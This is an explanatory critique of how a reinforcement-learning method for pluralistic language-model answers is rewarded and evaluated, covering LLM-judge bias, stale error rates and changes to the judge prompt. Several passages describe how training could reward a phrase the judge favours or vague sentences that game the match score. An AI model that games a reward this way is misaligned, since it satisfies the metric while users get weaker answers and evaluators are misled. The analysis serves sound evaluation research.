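The training method scores a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A judge that is equally strict with every answer does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the strictness. But a small bias towards some answers can have a large effect on training. If two equally fair answers score 0.80 and 0.85 because the judge gives higher scores to answers with a certain phrase, their scores become −1 and +1, just as 0.20 and 0.80 would. When the scores differ for no other reason, training reinforces the phrase as strongly as it would reinforce real fairness.

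The researchers partly avoided this by rounding the reward into steps. An answer that matches 40% of the views gets the same coverage reward as one that matches 59%, so small fluctuations in the match score usually don't change the reward.

They also tested the program that gives the reward on answers with known matches. They paraphrased views from the list by hand and checked whether each candidate program could pair every paraphrase with its original. The best of four small language models paired them all correctly 81.6% of the time. A similarity model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, reached 94.4% after further training and was used for the reward. That figure is the best of 112 settings on the same test, so it may be a little too high. The test also covered only paraphrases, not the vague or opposing sentences that a model might produce once it is rewarded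 for matches.

Training a model can make the judge's measured error rates obsolete. Suppose 20 of the model's 100 answers are unfair and the judge catches 14 of them, so its specificity is 0.70. If training turns those 14 into fair answers and leaves the other six alone, the judge misses every unfair answer that remains. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it now passes 95.3% of answers. Correcting with the old specificity gives (0.953 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65, or about 100.5%, when the true share of fair answers is 94%. After training, people have to label a new sample to measure the error rates again.

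A measure that played no part in the reward is useful for the same reason. The researchers used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to check how well answers covered the listed views. The trained version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.7, against 34.0 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B and 39.2 for Modular Pluralism, a system that combines several models. But the ranking could change with the inference model used. On questions with ten views, the trained Qwen model led Modular Pluralism 42.3 to 37.2 with the original inference model but trailed it 25.8 to 26.0 with a different one.

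The text that earns the reward can also differ from the text that people read. The trained models write a list of views and then a summary for the user, and the coverage reward depends only on the list. A small formatting reward encourages the model to mention the same viewpoints in the summary, but a user could still get a weak version of the opponents' case. Excluding the list, the trained models' answers are 314 to 349 tokens long, compared with 806 for an untrained Llama model asked for several perspectives, so these figures understate how much the trained models write.

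The researchers' modified judge prompt for OvertonBench shows how much a prompt's wording can affect scores. It tells the judge to look for at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. Under the original prompt, the judge might predict that an opponent of the car ban would give the fair answer a 2 or 3, because the answer ends up favouring a ban. Under the modified prompt, the same answer could get a 4, enough to count as coverage, because it clearly presents the opponents' case.

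*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* treats the new prompt as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original. Its benchmark scores come from the new prompt, so they can't be compared with OvertonBench's published scores. The paper reports no human ratings collected under the new wording. The new prompt also gives the judge only a person's written opinion, the condition with the largest errors in OvertonBench's pilot study. To check the new scores, someone would have to show people the answers, ask them the new question, and compare their replies with the judge's.
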